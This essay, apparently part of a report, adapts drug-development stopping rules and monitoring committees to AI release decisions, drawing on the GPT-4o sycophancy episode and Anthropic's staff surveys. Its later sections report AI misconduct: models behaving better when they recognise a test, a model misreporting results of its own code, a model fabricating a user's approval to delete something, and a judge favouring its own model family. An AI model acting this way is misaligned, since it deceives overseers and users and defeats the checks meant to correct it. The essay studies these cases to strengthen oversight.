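The rule begins with a target product profile, a document in which the company states the minimum and desired properties of the drug. *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development* (Frewer, 2018), a presentation of AstraZeneca's method, uses a cancer drug as an example. With standard treatment, half of patients go 10 months or more before their disease worsens. The new drug must extend that to at least 12 months, and the company hopes for 14.6. For overall survival, the minimum is no harm, and the company hopes for a positive trend. The profile also has a section for safety.

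Choosing these numbers takes judgement. *BOP2-DC* (2021), a statistical design for phase II trials, leaves the choice to the trialists, who consider clinical needs and what the market expects. *Implementation and pratical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development* (2022) adds rival drugs and information from patient organisations to these considerations. A company could still set its minimum too low, but it has to do so before anyone knows which number would let the project continue.

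### The three-zone rule

Thömmes, Sailer and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development*, credit Lalonde with introducing decision rules based on the estimated effect of a drug and the uncertainty around it. Frewer, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *Decision‐making in early clinical drug development*, set out a version with three outcomes: go, consider and stop. Before the trial, the company chooses four numbers:

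- The **lower reference value** is the smallest effect that would make the drug worth developing.
- The **target value** is the effect the company wants.
- The **false-go risk** is the chance of going on when the true effect is only the lower reference value. AstraZeneca typically accepts 20%.
- The **false-stop risk** is the chance of stopping when the true effect equals the target. AstraZeneca typically accepts 10%.

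The trial then produces an estimate of the effect and a standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true effect. Statisticians use these to calculate a range of plausible effects. The company can be 80% confident that the true effect is above the 20th percentile of this range, and 90% confident that it is below the 90th percentile. With the usual risks, the rule is as follows.

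| Decision | 20th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Above the lower reference value | Above the target value |
| Consider | At or below the lower reference value | Above the target value |
| Stop | Anywhere | At or below the target value |

The company therefore continues development if it is confident that the drug beats the minimum and the target is still plausible. It stops if it is confident that the drug falls short of the target. Otherwise, the trial is inconclusive, and the company looks at other evidence.

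Suppose a drug must improve patients' scores on a symptom scale by at least 5 points, the company wants 10, and the standard error is 3. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve, the 20th percentile is about 2.5 points below the estimate (0.84 × 3), and the 90th percentile is about 3.8 points above it (1.28 × 3).

| Estimate | 20th percentile | 90th percentile | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.5 | 12.8 | Go |
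| 7 | 4.5 | 10.8 | Consider |
| 6 | 3.5 | 9.8 | Stop |

The company continues the project if the estimate is above about 7.5 and stops if it is about 6.2 or lower. An estimate of 6 is better than the minimum, but the company still stops, because a drug that scores 6 in this trial is unlikely to be as good as the company wanted.

If the drug's true effect is 10, the company has a 10% chance of stopping, about a 10% chance of landing in the middle zone and about an 80% chance of continuing. If the true effect is only 5, those chances are 65%, 15% and 20%.

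A company that wants fewer mistakes has to accept more inconclusive results, unless it runs a larger trial. *Implementation and pratical aspects* gives the example of requiring 95% confidence both to go and to stop. In the trial above, the company would then go on only if the estimate exceeded 9.9, and stop only if it was 5.1 or lower. Estimates of 9, 7 and 6 would all be in the middle zone.

A very precise trial can show that a drug probably beats the minimum but also probably misses the target. With a standard error of 2, for example, an estimate of 7 would make the company 80% confident of the first and 90% confident of the second. Frewer's rule stops the project in this case, but *Implementation and pratical aspects* would also let a team choose in advance to treat such a result as "go" or "consider". If the team chose after the trial, it could pick whichever answer let the project continue.

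### What happens in the middle zone

Frewer treats a large middle zone as a defect in the design. In the cancer example, the company compares the two groups by their hazard ratio, which is the rate at which patients on the new drug get worse or die, divided by the rate for patients on standard treatment, so lower is better. The lower reference value is 0.83 and the target is 0.68. In the version that Thömmes and colleagues describe, the company continues if the observed ratio is below 0.72, stops if it is 0.86 or higher, and considers what to do if it falls in between.

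Frewer's slides also show that a larger trial is less likely to land in the middle zone. With 126 patients whose disease had worsened or who had died, a drug that only just met the minimum would have a 37.2% chance of landing there. AstraZeneca regards 30% or more as unacceptable. If the minimum is that 10% of patients respond to a drug and the target is 25%, a company needs 20 patients to keep the chance of landing in the middle zone to about 30%, and 35 to eliminate the zone.

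For results in the middle zone, a company can set a further rule based on a secondary measure, such as overall survival, or consider data on a competitor's similar drug. If the main result is a clear "go" or "stop", secondary measures do not count, so a team cannot justify continuing a failed drug by finding something else that improved. But Frewer also allows the decision to depend on the rest of the company's portfolio. A company short of money might drop a drug in the middle zone, while one with few other candidates might keep it. This is sensible business, but it means an outsider who saw only the trial results could not predict the company's decision.

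AstraZeneca introduced the rule in 2013. Teams must write their criteria before a study, and a governance body approves them when it decides whether to fund the study. It is harder to tell how closely the industry as a whole follows such rules. Thömmes and colleagues surveyed 101 people in early 2019, of whom 54 were statisticians and 15 sat on committees that make key decisions. About two-thirds said their companies followed preset rules as planned, or almost always did. About a third did not say this, even though the rules used numbers and the companies had written them for their own benefit. The sample was small and not representative, and people were reporting on their own employers.

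### AstraZeneca's 5R framework

AstraZeneca also has a framework for matters that are hard to reduce to one number. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes how the company reviewed its small-molecule drug projects from 2005 to 2010 and identified five factors that determined whether they succeeded. Project teams have to answer questions about each factor in this framework, which the company calls the five Rs.

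| Factor | What the team has to answer, roughly |
|---|---|
| Right target | How strong is the evidence that acting on this part of the body's chemistry will change the disease? |
| Right tissue | Does enough of the drug reach the place where it has to work? |
| Right safety | Is there a wide enough gap between a useful dose and a harmful one? |
| Right patient | Which patients are most likely to benefit? |
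| Right commercial potential | Will the drug be enough of an improvement that health systems will pay for it? |

The company added a sixth factor, the right culture, in which staff try to find out the truth about a project. Two experts could answer any of these questions differently from the same data, but the framework is useful because the team must answer each one, however strong its results on the others. OpenAI's testers did not have to answer such a question about sycophancy in GPT-4o.

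AstraZeneca staff reported in 2018 that the share of its drug candidates that succeeded from nomination to the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The framework may not have caused this increase. AstraZeneca overhauled its research because its results were poor, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one anyway. It also changed how it chose targets and tested safety, and it introduced Frewer's rule in the middle of the later period. A company can also raise its success rate by choosing less ambitious projects. The staff who reported the figures were AstraZeneca shareholders.

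Other companies improved over roughly the same years. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity*, found that 16 large drug companies together won approval for an average of 9.1 new drugs a year in 2001–2010 and 15.7 in 2011–2020. This is only a rough comparison, because their research spending also rose and a count of approvals is not a success rate. *The endless frontier?* also describes a recovery across the industry and notes that cancer research benefited from biomarkers, biological signs that help researchers match treatments to patients. To isolate the effect of the 5Rs, someone would need to compare AstraZeneca with similar companies that did not adopt them.

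EFPIA's *R&D productivity*, a summary by the European drug industry's trade association, describes an industry-wide comparison of 842 molecules from 416 companies. The strongest correlate of success was a high rate of stopping projects before phase II. This is some evidence for early stopping, but some of the correlation may be arithmetic. A company that drops its weak drugs early has fewer left to fail later, even if it hasn't discovered any more good ones.

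### Why failing projects are hard to stop

Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) argue in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* that the main obstacles to stopping failing projects early are behavioural, cultural and organisational, although better biological tests would help. They blame "progression-seeking" behaviour, in which staff try to move a project to the next phase whether or not it deserves to advance. The alternative is truth-seeking, or trying to find out whether the drug works.

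In *Unlocking Productivity in Biopharmaceutical R&D*, a report from the consultancy BCG, Tollman, Panier and colleagues explain why reasonable people push to keep a drug moving through development. Companies give bonuses, promotions and prestige to staff associated with successful drugs, and overlook or even penalise those whose projects end. Managers respond by stressing a drug's strengths, lobbying decision-makers before the formal meeting, or blaming weak results on a lack of funding. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* finds that companies still reward project leaders for how fast their compounds advance.

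The best statistical evidence comes from *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024), which studied more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that American companies began between 1985 and 2019. The average phase finished nearly a year late. Companies were less likely to stop projects that had run late, even though a delay should not make a drug look more promising. A one-standard-deviation increase in delay cut the chance of stopping by 4 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%.

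Differences in drug quality don't seem to explain the effect. Guenzel and Liu found no link between delay and several independent measures of a drug's quality. They also found a similar effect for delays caused by hospitals becoming busy with other trials, which should have nothing to do with the drug's merits. The effect was twice as strong if the chief executive in charge at the start of the phase was still there at the end. That fits the idea that people find it hard to abandon a project they are personally responsible for.

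McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020) point out in *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation* that a failing project takes up money and staff that could have gone to a better one. They expect small start-ups to be worse than large companies at stopping failing projects, because a start-up may have only one drug and hopes to sell itself to a buyer who believes in that drug.

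Peck and colleagues proposed a plan with seven steps. Under the plan, companies would admit the problem, stop calling terminated projects failures, and reward good decisions instead of good outcomes. They would also drop targets for moving projects forward unless those targets were combined with measures of quality, calculate what they give up by continuing each project, tell staff how their early decisions turned out, and explain the new approach to shareholders.

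A Chinese industry commentary, reposted by ipsvirus (2015) as *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?* ("Why is it so hard to terminate new drug projects?"), objects that this would have ended the development of some of the most successful drugs in history. The first animal test of statins found no effect, Prozac failed its first phase II trial, and the first drug of the type now used to reduce stomach acid was too toxic. Guenzel and Liu's findings partly support the objection. They found that companies' extra commitment to projects after delays made them more likely to bring to market drugs for diseases with few existing treatments, with no statistically significant increase in harm to patients. But it also crowded out new projects. These cases are a good reason to choose the false-stop risk carefully, but a company that never stopped a project would run out of money.

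### What carries over to AI releases

AI companies can copy drug developers by deciding in advance which results would stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI had favourable A/B tests and uneasy testers, and decided which mattered more only after it had seen both. If it had ranked them beforehand, the product team's enthusiasm for HH would have had less influence. *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (2026), a proposal for early cancer trials, gives an example in which a company considers its options for advancing a drug only if the drug meets separate requirements for effectiveness and toxicity, so high effectiveness cannot make up for too much toxicity. An AI company could likewise require its testers' approval before releasing a model, however much users liked it.

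AI companies can also copy the middle zone if they say what happens there. Testers' unease will often be too strong to ignore but not enough to justify abandoning a model. OpenAI's promise to weigh qualitative signals put every such case in a middle zone without specifying what the company would do next.

Drug developers also state what risk they will accept of wrongly continuing and of wrongly stopping. They commonly accept a higher risk of wrongly continuing, which makes sense after phase II because phase III and the regulator may still catch a bad drug. An AI company has no equivalent of phase III. If it wrongly goes ahead, the public gets the model, so it should accept much less than a 20% risk of that. It can withdraw a bad model faster than a drug company can repeat a trial, but OpenAI's users had HH for several days before it was withdrawn.

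Other parts of the method do not transfer well. Cancer researchers broadly agree on how to measure whether a disease has worsened, and can compare trials, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model seems slightly off. Drug development is also slower. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and respondents to the survey by Thömmes and colleagues said that decisions about a drug programme often took weeks or more than a month after the results arrived. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o so often that a month's deliberation would have taken up a large part of the time between releases.

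The most important difference is that a drug company that continues with a useless drug usually wastes its own money on a phase III trial and then fails to win approval. It therefore has a selfish reason to obey its stopping rule, though many projects still continue for too long. OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to release HH, and HH was bringing users back more often. An AI company therefore has less reason to follow a stopping rule it wrote for itself. Drug companies' go/no-go rules are also mostly internal, so they offer little guidance on proving to outsiders that a company obeyed its rule.

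### A three-zone rule for testers' flags

Under the rewritten promise in the previous section, the reviewer could clear a model even if all ten testers objected. A three-zone version of the promise would limit that power.

| Testers who record "not ready" | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | It releases the model and publishes any objection. |
| 2 or 3 | It holds the model while the reviewer looks for the cause. Within three working days, ten new testers who do not know the first result repeat the test. OpenAI releases the model only if at most one of them objects and the reviewer has explained the original concern in writing. Otherwise it withholds this version. |
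| 4 or more | It withholds this version, and the reviewer cannot clear it. OpenAI must change the model and start again with new testers. |

A report of serious danger from even one tester would still block the release until the reviewer had dealt with it.

To choose the cut-offs, OpenAI would have to define acceptable and unacceptable models. Suppose a model is acceptable if 5% of all suitable testers would object to it, and unacceptable if 40% would. If testers judge independently and the reviewer never blocks a model, the chances are as follows.

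| Share of testers who would object | Released after the first test | Sent to a second test | Withheld after the first test | Released in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 37.6% | 50.3% | 12.1% | 56.5% |
| 40% | 4.6% | 33.6% | 61.8% | 6.2% |

The rule works well for models that are clearly good or clearly bad. It works much less well when only one tester in five would notice a model's fault, and OpenAI would release such a model more often than not. GPT-4o may have had this kind of fault, since only some of its testers were uneasy. Requiring all ten new testers to approve would lower the release rate for such models to 43%, but it would raise the share of acceptable models wrongly withheld from 0.8% to 3.5%. Neither setting is obviously right, but OpenAI would have to choose one in advance, and outsiders could criticise its choice.

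Repeated testing would weaken the rule further. Drug statisticians face this problem with interim analyses, which are checks made before a trial has finished. In Frewer's cancer example, one early check raised the chance of stopping a good drug from 10.0% to 15.2%. For an AI company, repeated testing raises the chance of releasing a bad model. Suppose OpenAI tests five versions of an unacceptable model, adjusting it each time without fixing the fault. Each version has a 6.2% chance of release, so the chance that at least one is released is about 27%. OpenAI would therefore have to limit the number of attempts, or at least publish how many versions it had tested before one passed.

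## Collecting and counting testers' judgements

The release rates calculated for the three-zone rule assumed that ten testers judge independently. But real testers work in the same office, face the same launch date and talk to each other. If the first person to speak in a meeting calls the model fine, the next nine verdicts may add little information. How a company collects its testers' judgements therefore matters as much as the cut-off it applies to them.

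### A procedure for ten testers

The rewritten promise already requires the company to name its testers in advance and collect a verdict of "ready" or "not ready" from each. The company could take five steps to make those verdicts more independent and more useful.

1. The company includes some testers who did not help to build the model and some who use chatbots much as customers do.
2. Each tester works alone with two unlabelled models, the new one and the one already in service, in random order, and gives a verdict on each without knowing which is new. Testers bring tasks of their own as well as a few that the company sets.
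3. A tester who records "not ready" writes down a reason, even a vague one, and picks out the conversation that best shows the problem.
4. The company locks these answers. Only then do the testers read each other's reasons and discuss them.
5. The company counts the locked verdicts. Testers may change their minds after the discussion, and the company records the second count too, but the first one decides.

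A tester's reason for a judgement and the conversation behind it give whoever decides on the launch something to investigate, which OpenAI's managers seem to have lacked when testers told them that GPT-4o felt slightly off. Discussion also helps with this, because one tester's vague unease may match another's clear example. But it also lets a senior or confident colleague change other testers' minds, so the count has to come before the discussion.

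Blinding testers to which model the company wants to launch makes it harder for them to go easy on that model. Blinding will never be perfect, since people can often tell two models apart by their style.

Comparing a new model with the current one mostly shows what has changed. According to Sam Altman, GG, the version in service in April 2025, was already too sycophantic, so a tester who compared HH with GG might have noticed only the increase. Adding a third, older model that the company trusts would help testers notice faults that build up over several updates.

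The company can also include models whose quality it already knows. For OpenAI, the withdrawn GPT-4o update would be an obvious choice. The share of testers who flag known bad models estimates how often testers catch a fault, and the share who flag a model that has served users well for months estimates how often they raise false alarms. Ten testers judging five known bad models would produce 50 verdicts. If the true catch rate were 60% and the verdicts were independent, the estimate would usually be within about 14 percentage points of the true rate.

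### Measuring agreement

Once several people have judged the same models, the company can measure how much they agree. Suppose two testers, A and B, each try the same 20 models.

| | B flags the model | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags the model** | 3 | 2 |
| **A does not** | 2 | 13 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 models, or 80%. But each of them flags a quarter of the models, and two people who each flagged a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time. They would both flag a model 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25) and both clear it 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75).

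Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance matters most when flags are rare. If A and B each flagged one model out of 20, but not the same one, they would agree on 18 of the 20 models, or 90%. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa would be slightly below zero. A company could therefore accurately report "90% agreement between testers" even though the two testers never flagged the same model.

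Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people. For ten testers, some of whom may miss a session or rate their unease on a graded scale, statisticians often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. People interpret alpha much as they do kappa.

A low agreement score indicates that testers notice different things or mean different things by "not ready", and their written reasons should show which. A high score does not show that the testers are right, because ten testers who all enjoy flattery would wrongly agree that a sycophantic model is ready.

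### How many flags should stop a launch

In this illustrative example, ten testers judge independently. Each flags a bad model 60% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and one candidate in ten is bad.

| Flags needed to block | Bad models caught | Good models stopped | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 65% | 15% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 26% | 30% |
| 3 | 99% | 7% | 61% |
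| 4 | 95% | 1% | 89% |

Blocking a release on a single flag would stop most good models, because ten testers who each raise a false alarm one time in ten will usually produce at least one between them. If 100 of every 1,000 candidate models are bad, a three-flag rule would block 99 of them and 63 of the 900 good ones, so 61% of its 162 blocks would be correct. The rule would still be a good one, although a manager could fairly complain that about four blocks in ten were mistakes.

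Raising the cut-off from three flags to four would stop about 52 fewer good models in every 1,000 candidates and let through about four more bad ones. Which is better depends on how harmful a bad model is compared with a delay. The cut-off can be lower if the rule only holds a model for a few days while someone investigates than if it withholds the model.

These testers are not very accurate individually, and they don't agree much either, with a kappa of only 0.18 between any two of them. Suppose they confer before judging and all adopt the view of whoever speaks first. Kappa rises to 1, and a company that judged its panel by agreement would prefer this arrangement, even though the panel is now only as accurate as a single tester. It catches 60% of bad models instead of 99%, and stops 10% of good ones instead of 7%.

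### When every tester misses the same fault

The three-flag rule works because different testers catch what others miss. Suppose half the bad models have faults that no tester can detect, so each tester flags them only 10% of the time, as often as a good model. The rule then catches 53% of bad models, and only 46% of the models it blocks are bad.

Hiring more testers does not help catch bad models. With twenty testers and a five-flag rule, the company would stop fewer good models but catch only 52% of bad ones, because the hidden half of the bad models still look good to every tester. Blocking on one flag out of ten would raise the catch rate to 83%, but would also stop 65% of good models.

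Testers who resemble each other are likely to miss the same things. OpenAI wrote that its testers had "internalized the Model Spec", which should make them better at spotting departures from it than problems it doesn't cover. Lambert suggests that many people at leading AI companies are out of touch with the average user because they work with clever prompts or special versions of the models. A tester who uses a chatbot mainly to write code may never see how it answers someone who is lonely.

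Fatigue also lowers the catch rate. A tester who has found nothing in three hours of probing a chatbot will probably read the replies less closely in the fourth. The rarity of faults makes this worse. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Looking for a tool is much simpler than judging a chatbot, but the result is another reason to include known bad models, which give testers something to find.

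Commercial pressure has a similar effect. If the testers in the example withheld half their flags to avoid delaying their colleagues, each would flag a bad model 30% of the time, and the three-flag rule would catch 62% of bad models. The company could compensate by lowering the cut-off to two, which would raise the catch rate to 85%, but only if it knew testers were withholding flags.

Managers are under pressure too. Lambert thinks researchers and engineers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that a large set of good scores can lead them to think the scores are complete. A count of flags may help, since "four of ten testers would not release this" is harder to dismiss than "some testers were uneasy".

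### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has published unusually detailed counts of its employees' impressions. These concern a capability rather than a personality, but they raise the same problems. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework set a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic was already surveying staff about how they used its models when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

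By February 2026 the survey had become the main evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests for this threshold that they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether, with three months of work on the software and tools around it, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure roles, whereas previous surveys had concentrated on heavy users.

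Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then spoke to the five who had not answered "unlikely", and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, though it expected "many" for a model that had crossed it.

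METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. One of its main objections was that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered everything below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 49% and one who put it at 1% would have ticked the same box. METR also thought the wording might nudge people towards low answers. Staff learned from the survey's title and opening that the results would help to decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

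METR considered the follow-up a minor problem. It had seen only summaries of those conversations and found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But it found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen "unlikely" answers and one person who had not said. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

The follow-up deserves more criticism than that, because Anthropic went back only to the five. Some of them may well have misread the question, but so may some of the eleven. If a company re-examines only the answers that would cause it trouble, the number of those answers can only fall. Under the five-step procedure, Anthropic would have published five of 16 as the deciding count and reported any later changes of mind beside it.

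METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. It recommended asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and allowing answers such as "below 1%".

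Anthropic repeated the survey for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, this time with 18 people. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations would have lowered these numbers, but it published the first answers without holding any. This made the count more trustworthy, though it carried less weight in Anthropic's decision, which rested mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer formed that judgement by talking to employees and watching them work, and the company conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

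To give outsiders some idea of that basis, Anthropic published several examples of the model's failures. In one, the model had finished speeding up a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. Readers can judge from such an example whether a competent researcher would behave that way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gave outsiders less to examine. Anthropic again relied mainly on its experience of using the model every day, but described the failures only in general terms. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 scored below 85% on an internal test of diagnosing problems its engineers had already solved. Anthropic believes a true replacement for its researchers would score at least 85%.

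Employees may also misjudge how much a model helps them. On average, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. METR suspected that this was too high. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

By November 2026 Anthropic's judgement about automated research was in dispute. Its threshold was now a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling of the pace, and the company saw no sustained doubling caused by AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on evidence including internal performance data, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models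 on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejected Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. He called Anthropic's judgements in borderline cases "a function of vibes", but accepted that most of them turn out well. The estimate was so close to the threshold, and the range so wide, that careful people could reach either verdict.

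### Using models as testers

Companies now also use AI models to judge behaviour. In the automated behavioural audit for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model probed Mythos 5.1 in a simulated situation. The investigator could play the user, make up tool results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scored Mythos 5.1's behaviour from the transcript on several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy, warmth and condescension. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

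This resembles what OpenAI's testers did in April 2025, but on a far larger scale. The investigator doesn't get tired, and the company can run the same scenarios on every new model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than the company's recent models but also less warm than Mythos 5, a kind of finding that companies could once get only from people.

The audit is much less independent than its size suggests. Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it investigated, and Mythos 5 did all the judging. Running four thousand sessions reduces the effect of chance, but any kind of problem that Mythos 5 fails to detect would be missed in all of them, and the model under test is closely related to it. Anthropic checks for favouritism and found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to do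 so. That did not affect this audit, but it would matter if Mythos 5.1 judged a later one. A company could reduce the problem by using judges from several developers.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, that very long conversations get little coverage, and that most sessions are in English. It accepts that no feasible number of sessions could characterise very rare behaviour. An audit of 4,100 sessions would have only about a one-in-three chance of encountering a fault that appears in one session in 10,000.

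Researchers often validate model judges by checking whether they agree with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 and human experts chose the better of two chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. If each answer won about half the time, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.70 and 0.62.

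Judges have become far more capable since then, but the study measured agreement about which answer people preferred. Users also preferred HH's answers, so a judge that predicted their preferences perfectly would have recommended releasing HH.

People can also miss cheating that a model judge catches. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. When an automated grader marked some attempts as cheating, peralice skimmed them and suspected bugs in the grader, because the model's explanations sounded so honest. A tester in a hurry might have cleared the model at that point, but a closer reading showed that it had misreported the numbers in its own code.

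### Models that recognise a test

In the example where half the bad models get past every tester, something must hide the fault from all the testers at once. The model may behave well because it picks up signs that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied distinguish internally between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

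A model that recognises a test may not behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that mentioning being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. It also notes that an outside evaluator once declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

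More recent evidence from Anthropic's models is less comforting. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to score how much its awareness of being tested affects its choices. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to link that awareness to something the model did, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic did not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

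For one task, peralice measured the effect directly by adding a line at the start of the prompt to tell the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to mislead a panel of testers.

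A company could check its testers' verdicts the same way, by replaying their conversations with and without a line announcing a test. If the model behaves much better with the line, its good behaviour in front of testers is weak evidence of how it will treat users. A small difference would be less informative, because the model may have recognised the test without being told.

A company can also check a model by monitoring its own staff's ordinary use, since they are trying to get work done and have no reason to make the model suspicious. Anthropic did this and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it made up a quotation from the user. A tester would probably not have seen this in an afternoon. But employees of an AI company mostly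 use its models for work, so their conversations are weak evidence of how the model will treat someone who asks for advice about stopping their medication.

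## Who can stop a launch and who can overrule them

Testers' verdicts protect users only if someone can act on them. In April 2025 OpenAI's testers could say they were uneasy about HH but could not stop its release, and the managers who could stop it were pleased with its ratings. A company therefore has to decide who may stop a release, who may lift the stop, and who has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear.

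### Four ways to divide the decision

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice only.** Testers or experts recommend, and executives decide. | One person answers for the decision. Advisers can speak freely, because a false alarm costs little. | Executives can ignore the advice without anyone outside the company finding out. |
| **A veto for testers.** | Good scores cannot outweigh the judgement of people who have used the model. | Mistaken testers can hold back a good model. The company can also choose testers who rarely object. |
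| **A veto for an independent body.** | Its members gain nothing from a launch. | It knows only what the company tells it, and its members may have ties to the company after all. |
| **A stop that an executive can lift with written reasons.** | A false alarm costs a few days, and a named person has to answer the objection. | The person under the most pressure to launch decides whether the reasons are good enough. |

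OpenAI had the first arrangement when it released HH. Mowshowitz proposes a collective veto for expert testers. If they agreed that a model felt wrong, the company would have to persuade them otherwise before launching it.

Letting any one of ten testers stop a launch would block most good models, given the false-alarm rates in the previous section. This is the usual objection to a single veto, and it applies much less if three or four testers must agree. A harder problem is that testers are employees, so a veto exposes them to pressure from colleagues and possible retaliation from managers. Testers may also know little about the consequences of a delay.

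### Data monitoring committees

Drug companies face a similar conflict during a trial, because the people running it want it to succeed. For many large trials, the company appoints a data monitoring committee, a panel of outsiders who review the results as they accumulate. Its members usually include doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. Before seeing any results, the committee and the company agree on a charter that covers membership, conflicts of interest, the timing of meetings, and the results that should make the committee consider stopping the trial.

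The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes two kinds of session in its 2006 guidance on clinical trial data monitoring committees. Company staff may attend the open session, which covers topics such as recruitment and data quality. In the closed session, the members compare the treatment groups, usually with only the statistician who prepared the figures present. Afterwards the committee tells the company whether it recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, but does not share the figures. This keeps staff from treating or recruiting patients differently because they know which treatment is doing better. The closed session also prevents anyone with a stake in the drug from arguing with the members while they read the results.

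The charter normally includes statistical boundaries, because repeated looks at the data make false alarms more likely. If a committee compares two equally good treatments five times, at the usual 5% standard each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference at least once. One common set, the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, keeps the overall chance near 5% by being very strict early on. At the first of five looks, the difference must be so large that chance would produce it only about five times in a million, while at the last look the threshold is about four times in a hundred.

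Committees treat these boundaries as guidelines. In the CHARM trials of candesartan, a heart failure drug, an early drop in deaths crossed the boundary for stopping, but the committee let the trials continue. By the end, the difference in deaths had shrunk to 9% and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. In 2000 and 2001, the board monitoring the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women, had the investigators warn participants of small increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. It let the trial continue because the overall balance of benefits and harms was uncertain. The board recommended stopping in May 2002, after the results for breast cancer crossed their boundary and a combined index of benefits and harms pointed towards harm.

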